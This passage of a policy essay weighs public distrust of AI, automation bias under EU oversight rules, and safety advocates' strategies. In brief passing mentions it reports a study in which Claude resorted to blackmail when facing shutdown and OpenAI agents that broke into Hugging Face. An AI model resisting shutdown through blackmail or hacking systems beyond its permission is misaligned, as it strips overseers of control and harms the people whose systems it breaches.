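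One of the 15 is "societal dependence and public support". As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, it becomes easier to see what people would lose if it were restricted. Investors will have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI keeps improving. Voters may support further development because AI has contributed to medical breakthroughs or become a companion, or because companies promise such benefits later. Barnett rates this dependence and support "difficult" to reverse, between the political influence of AI companies ("reversible") and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model ("almost impossible" to reverse).

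These ratings are Barnett's judgments rather than measurements. He also grants that harms such as job losses and criminal misuse might counteract public support for AI. His list of trends that could close the window if they continue includes the spread of chips, new training methods, automated AI research and more capable models, but not public opinion.

If people became less averse to AI, restricting it would become more disruptive, mainly because they would depend on it more. A tax office whose managers trust AI will give it more work. Once the clerks who knew the old procedures have left, restricting the AI will disrupt the office even if the managers no longer trust it. Barnett would limit this disruption by letting people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous, so voters would give up only future improvements. But if a government waited until a dangerous model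 was in wide use, it would have to take away something people relied on.

### Can appointed overseers replace wary users?

The European Union's AI Act includes rules meant to guarantee some scepticism. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with enough competence, training and authority.

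Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more than a human presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's older data protection law, which forbids certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing and therefore seems to require only that a human take part. But the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not start to apply until late 2027, and experiments suggest that effective oversight is hard to achieve.

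*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, so the training evidently did not protect them from the errors.

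Specialists who know they are checking AI also miss many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

Discrimination may be harder still to catch, since an unfair recommendation can look reasonable in any single case. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes a study in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, they often put their company's interests ahead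 of fairness.

Overseers can also fail by rejecting good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations and that some do better than the algorithm. The judges who do worse are more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Irlenbusch cites a teacher recruitment experiment in Ghana in which AI alone outperformed AI combined with human evaluators, because the evaluators ignored its recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading.

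Better design improves these results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which doctors learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. But the signal came from three other AI models, so it might miss an error that all the models shared. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative" AI, which offers evidence for and against possible answers instead of recommending one. Participants chose which legal provision applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with this approach than with a conventional system that explained its answer.

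Informal checks can catch errors that formal ones miss. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors and an official reviewer catches 44 of them, the same share as in *EduPanel*. If the people affected catch a fifth of the remaining 56, about 45 errors survive. If they come to trust the system and catch only 2%, about 55 survive. To offset that, the reviewer would have to catch 54 errors instead of 44, which seems achievable with better design. But usually no official reviewer checks what a chatbot tells someone about a debt or a rash, so nobody else would catch the errors that person misses.

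Formal oversight may reduce people's wariness of AI. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they learn that a human is involved in the decision. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks whether oversight could therefore create unwarranted trust. A rejected job applicant who reads that a person reviewed the decision may not challenge it, even if that person spent only ten seconds on her file. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight, which would at least show whether such assurances are justified.

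### The case for calibrated trust

Critics of aversion to AI can reply that society would lose little, because aversion was never a good guide to danger. People only partly distinguish good AI from bad, and they mostly resist uses that have little to do with catastrophic risks. Irlenbusch argues that society should aim for calibrated trust and rules that make systems accountable. A patient who accepts a well-tested model for reading scans and refuses an untested one is safer than one who is vaguely suspicious of both.

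Some evidence suggests that people can learn to be sceptical of a particular danger without becoming more distrustful in general. Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced how much their opinions changed by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and had no significant effect on their trust in generative AI. But participants read it just before the conversation, when it was easiest to remember, and the researchers did not test whether it would also make people resist accurate information.

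Other warnings have had wider effects. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who had reason to think a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive, and their general trust in chatbots also fell slightly (d = −0.10). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence but did not eliminate it.

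Calibrated trust would be a better check than general aversion, but it is harder to achieve because someone has to find out how reliable each system is and tell its users. Without that information, people can trust a bad system as readily as a good one, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues showed. General aversion doesn't depend on test results, so it can offer some protection against a new system that nobody has examined. Losing that protection would matter less once testing and oversight worked well, but aversion may fade before then.

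### Can disapproval take over?

Rising disapproval of AI could offset the political effects of falling aversion to its judgment. A voter who is angry about job losses can support limits on AI developers even if she thinks AI gives excellent answers. Barnett's plan would also let her keep the chatbot she already uses, so she would lose little right away by voting for restraint. If AI puts many people out of work, the reaction he mentions as a caveat could outweigh the public support he worries about.

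Disapproval does much less to catch errors. It may preserve some demand for human services, since people with moral objections to AI use it less, but it doesn't give anyone the skill to check a scan or a contract. Someone who dislikes AI companies may still accept a wrong figure in a chatbot's advice about her pension.

AI companies may also try to win the public over. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects decay, which suggests that companies would have to reach people repeatedly to have much lasting effect, but a company with a popular chatbot could do so every day.

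Disapproval is likely to restrain AI more before people depend on it than after. An accounting firm's staff may resent AI and vote for limits on new models, but if they can no longer do the accounts without the model they have, they are unlikely to support switching it off.

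## Should safety advocates welcome distrust or work against it?

Public disapproval restrains AI most before people depend on it, so safety advocates have to decide soon how to respond. Some want to turn anger over jobs, children and data centres into political power. Others think a popular movement would hurt their cause, and still others want to reduce distrust or make it more accurate. In 2026 public anger grew mostly without their help and changed some policies, but it was rarely about catastrophic risk. That record favours working with angry voters on true complaints, correcting false ones, and asking for rules that cover what AI companies do internally.

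### Starting from everyday harms

Few people protest out of fear of extinction from AI. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Some safety advocates therefore want to start with harms that people already feel.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, supports this with a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, had them read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the group's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Nobody has run a comparable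 trial in the United States, where people may respond differently.

The post also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) also argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

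Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that job losses, surveillance and data centres are "symptoms" of a deeper problem, which is that nobody holds a few billionaires to account. He thinks safety advocates fear the same problem. He also expects Congress to legislate on AI whatever those advocates do, so the groups that organise will decide what the law covers.

Public distrust and safety concerns overlap on some policies. A voter who distrusts billionaires and a researcher who fears losing control of AI can both support letting outside auditors into AI companies. But a law that protects households from higher electricity bills does nothing to make AI models safer.

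*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes that the public make AI impossible for politicians to ignore and that experts write the rules. It cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram, public attention moved from bad posts to the design of the platforms, and the law went much further than the original complaint. But that law governs products that most people use. Turning anger about chatbots into rules on automated AI research is harder, because most people never see that research.

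Some advocates would encourage nearly any opposition to AI, because it can make companies more careful even when a particular measure fails. They doubt that moderation works. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a fairly mild bill that would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits for the largest models. Several AI companies fought it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. But a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the safety plans and dropped the audits, so moderate lobbying achieved something.

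A broad coalition would also include people who disagree about the danger. Some opponents of AI think it could kill everyone, while others dismiss such warnings as industry hype, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, another forum post, accepts that a broad coalition involves "ideological discomfort". Its example is Alexei Navalny, who it says worked with white supremacists against Putin. His case is also a warning, because Amnesty International stopped calling him a prisoner of conscience for a time in 2021 over xenophobic remarks he had made years earlier.

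PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Someone who joins because they worry about job losses has therefore at least agreed to a pause.

### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht urged funders and safety organisations to stay away from attempts to build a popular movement. He later told a reader that he doesn't object to people engaging with AI policy, only to organisations strategically "building and incubating" that engagement.

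He argues that useful safety policy keeps changing, while popular movements hold on to fixed demands. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would soon have had an unworkable demand. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united people with very different grievances because it had one goal, and their support did not carry over to other causes. Modest measures such as whistleblower protection are easier to revise, but too dull to draw mass support. Campaigners in 2026 did rally around a simple demand, a halt to new data centres.

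Leicht also thinks a safety movement would have no visible measure of success. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and still track their progress by counting deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Campaigns against data centres do have something to count, because, as ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* points out, every data centre is tangible and needs permits that officials can refuse. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But these totals are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because campaigners could win many local fights while progress inside AI companies continued.

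Leicht predicted that more popular causes would take over the movement. Several have claimed the data-centre protests as their own. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents them as the working-class coalition the left has long wanted, and ZNetwork recommends them to climate organisers. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) argues that organisers should avoid "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence" and campaign against concentrated wealth and power.

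Officials can also address the popular complaints and ignore the others. By March 2026 President Trump was accepting some measures on child safety and electricity prices while still seeking American dominance in AI, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Leicht had expected this of a movement whose supporters care about many things other than safety. But safety advocates had not built the data-centre movement, so this was not a case of others taking over a movement they had started. The same events support McCoy's reply that populist politics would come to AI with or without safety advocates.

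Leicht also worries that organised campaigning makes genuine support look manufactured. He argues that when senators removed the moratorium on state AI laws, they believed the opposition to it was spontaneous. A politician cares about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of what many more voters think, and a crowd that donors paid to assemble is no longer such a sign. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that safety advocates are now turning to videos by social media influencers. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs a pro-AI super PAC, has complained of "unaccountable dark money".

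That charge seems to have done little to protect data centres, because the results of dozens of local votes are hard to dismiss. It might still work against rules on frontier models, because those have not been put to a similar vote.

Leicht's fear of guilt by association came true within months. On 10 April 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* reports that investigators found writings in which he warned that AI would probably end in human extinction. According to The AI Daily Brief, Andreessen said that preachers of an "apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) also blamed "doom rhetoric". The man had reportedly posted on the public chat server of PauseAI,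 which condemned the attack. *You can’t trust violence*, by a safety advocate, calls the blame a double standard and predicts that violence would help critics discredit the movement.

Campaigns about everyday harms carry the same danger. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre. The note on his doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS", according to Sun (2026) in *AI populism's warning shots*. In *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*, Karpf objects to grouping a man who throws a firebomb with residents who attend zoning meetings.

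Research on climate protest suggests that peaceful disruption does less damage than Leicht feared. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study in which such protests turned people against the activists but did not seem to reduce support for their cause. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial in which reading about disruptive protests made people slightly more supportive of environmental policies but slightly less likely to call themselves environmentalists. These protesters blocked roads and threw soup at paintings, so the results may not apply to firebombings. Leicht adds that radicals help moderates only if the public can tell them apart, which is harder when both have the same funders.

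He would prefer narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Unions could do the same for jobs, and artists for copyright. Such groups would be harder for other causes to take over, and their mistakes would not discredit safety researchers. Encode also co-sponsored SB 53, so a group like this can help regulate frontier models. But no group of voters suffers from automated AI research the way illustrators suffer from image generators, so the most serious risks may have no natural constituency.

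Leicht misjudged how soon AI would enter election campaigns. In the summer of 2026 he said he would not be surprised if the midterms were still "fairly quiet" on the subject, according to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, but the campaigns were far from quiet. He also doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, however, and by November it had not.

### Ng's case for winning trust back

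In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng warns that public distrust slows adoption, makes harmful laws more likely and blocks valuable projects, such as a Google data centre in Indiana that local protests stopped. He puts much of the blame on AI companies that exaggerate the danger of their products to make them seem powerful.

His example is an Anthropic study in which the company's model Claude resorted to blackmail when facing shutdown. Skilled researchers had worked hard to leave the model few options, he writes, but news reports led many people to think the behaviour had occurred naturally.

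Ng wants the field to build more useful products, train people to use them and speak truthfully about harms, because he does not think better publicity would be enough. Noetel's Australian survey suggests that independent checks would help too.

His case is strongest for driverless taxis and AI that reads scans, where refusing a good system does harm and probably does little to prevent a catastrophe. It is weaker at explaining why people are afraid. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so hype cannot account for all the worry about AI acting against its makers' wishes. Much disapproval also concerns jobs and power, and a junior accountant who fears that AI will replace her may understand the technology well.

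### Making distrust accurate

Researchers such as Irlenbusch favour calibrated trust. In politics, this would mean opposing particular systems and companies for reasons that someone can check.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that vague hostility to "AI" helps the companies it is aimed at. The term covers chatbots, small programs that look for tumours, and superintelligent machines that do not exist. People who treat all of these as one powerful thing repeat the companies' sales pitch, because a product that could destroy civilisation sounds valuable. If their fear leads to expensive licences, large developers can afford them more easily than small rivals.

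Luccioni and LaCroix also think this way of talking hides who is responsible. Calling the agents that hacked Hugging Face "rogue" made a security failure at OpenAI look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology. They recommend naming the exact system and applying laws that already cover companies in general, such as those on negligence and consumer protection. A court can then ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care without first defining AI.

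This advice is sound, but Luccioni and LaCroix overstate how much fear helps the companies. Data-centre shares fell after the November elections, so investors did not treat hostility as free advertising. Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites contrary evidence from experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

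Outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps to itself, so doubt about the developer's assurances is warranted until someone independent has checked them. But such doubts may have little political force, because more people will protest against a data centre than against a poor audit of a model they have never heard of.

### Useful mistakes

Advocates who want more resistance to AI can benefit from beliefs they think are false. Campaigns against data centres tend to focus on water use, a problem that Understanding AI calls greatly exaggerated. Luccioni and LaCroix count water depletion among the real harms, and its severity may differ from town to town. But a safety advocate at a town meeting who knows that the figure on everyone's placards is wrong has to decide whether to say so.

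She might stay quiet because corrections can sound condescending and lose allies, and because the residents have other reasons to object. Nobody has a duty to correct every mistake they hear, but repeating the figure or paying for the placards would be dishonest. Her silence is also hard to defend if the residents would drop their opposition once they knew the truth, because she would be using them for a purpose they might not share. Her silence matters much less if they would still object to the noise and the electricity bills.

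Some mistaken beliefs also hurt the people who hold them. A resident who is wrong about water loses little, but a woman who wrongly believes that a well-tested system misreads mammograms may miss an early diagnosis. An advocate who leaves her with that belief risks her health for a safety benefit that may never come.

Tolerating false alarms also makes true ones less useful. Suppose a legislator thinks that 10% of new models are dangerous. If an advocate warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, her warning about a model should raise his estimate of the chance that it is dangerous to 50%. If she instead warns about 60% of the safe ones because she thinks any alarm helps the cause, his estimate should rise only to about 14%. Safety advocates ask people to believe in dangers that few can check for themselves, so they depend heavily on a reputation for accuracy.

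Ng disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but says he respects them. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he asks whether opponents of AI hold consistent positions or just promote whichever worry will sway the public at the time. Some safety advocates do test their messages. Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to run such experiments and promised to publish the results.

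Campaigners can honestly research which real harms move people, but hiding the purpose of their campaign is deceptive. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his primary concern and that everyday harms are "side roads" towards it. Voters who hear him say that can decide whether to support a campaign with that aim. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another forum post, calls for a movement that engages everyone but rejects pretending to share their politics.

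### Out of public view

A backlash could make AI development harder to watch. Leicht told ChinaTalk that hasty safety rules tend to restrict the models that developers release, but that in the most frightening scenarios, someone steals a model used only inside the company or the developer loses control of it. If a rule delayed a model's release by six months but left internal use alone, the company's researchers could use the model during that time while the public had no chance to find its faults. In his essay against a movement, Leicht warned that campaigners might count this as a victory.

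Hostile publicity could have a similar effect without any new law. If a company publishes a test in which its model tried blackmail and then gets alarming television coverage, it has a reason to publish less next time. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Public worry can also make companies more open, as it apparently did when Anthropic published its automation figures.

Legislators can reduce the danger of secrecy by regulating models as soon as developers start using them internally. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. That danger is therefore a better reason for advocates to ask for rules on internal use than to avoid public campaigns.

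Companies can also build abroad. Leicht thinks developers could add a few gigawatts of data centres in Australia fairly quickly. He sees an advantage in spreading them among allied countries, because no single government would then control them all. But an American state that drives data centres away gives up some of its leverage over the companies that use them.

A slowdown that helped with catastrophic risk might disappoint many protesters. Leicht rejects an indefinite pause as politically impossible but thinks a modest, coordinated slowdown could work. Developers would shift some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. Everyday AI might then spread faster while frontier models improved more slowly, which is nearly the opposite of what people who dislike AI in schools and offices want.

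### What each position assumes

Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has little time to educate the public and may accept allies who care about other things. Even successful movements can be slow. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, but it took two decades to get a ban through Parliament, according to Transformer. Someone who expects the danger much later, or not at all, has more reason to worry about the benefits people lose by waiting.

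The mismatch between distrust and catastrophic risk matters both to advocates who think they can redirect public anger and to those who think they can't. The table shows the beliefs that best support each position. People can combine these beliefs differently, and two people who agree on all three questions may still disagree about whether a movement would keep to its purpose.

| Position | When AI becomes dangerous | How distrust relates to the gravest risks | Cost of delay |
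|---|---|---|---|
| Use distrust | Within a few years, too soon to rely on experts alone | Misses them now, but voters could turn their anger on developers | Small compared with the risk |
| Do not build a movement | Soon, but officials can still act on expert advice | Misses them, and organisers could not redirect it reliably | Less important than the damage from bad policy |
| Counter distrust | Far in the future, or never | There is little catastrophic risk for it to reduce | Large |
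| Make distrust accurate | Late enough to test systems and publicise the results | Misses them now, but better information could redirect it | Large for well-tested systems, small for untested ones |
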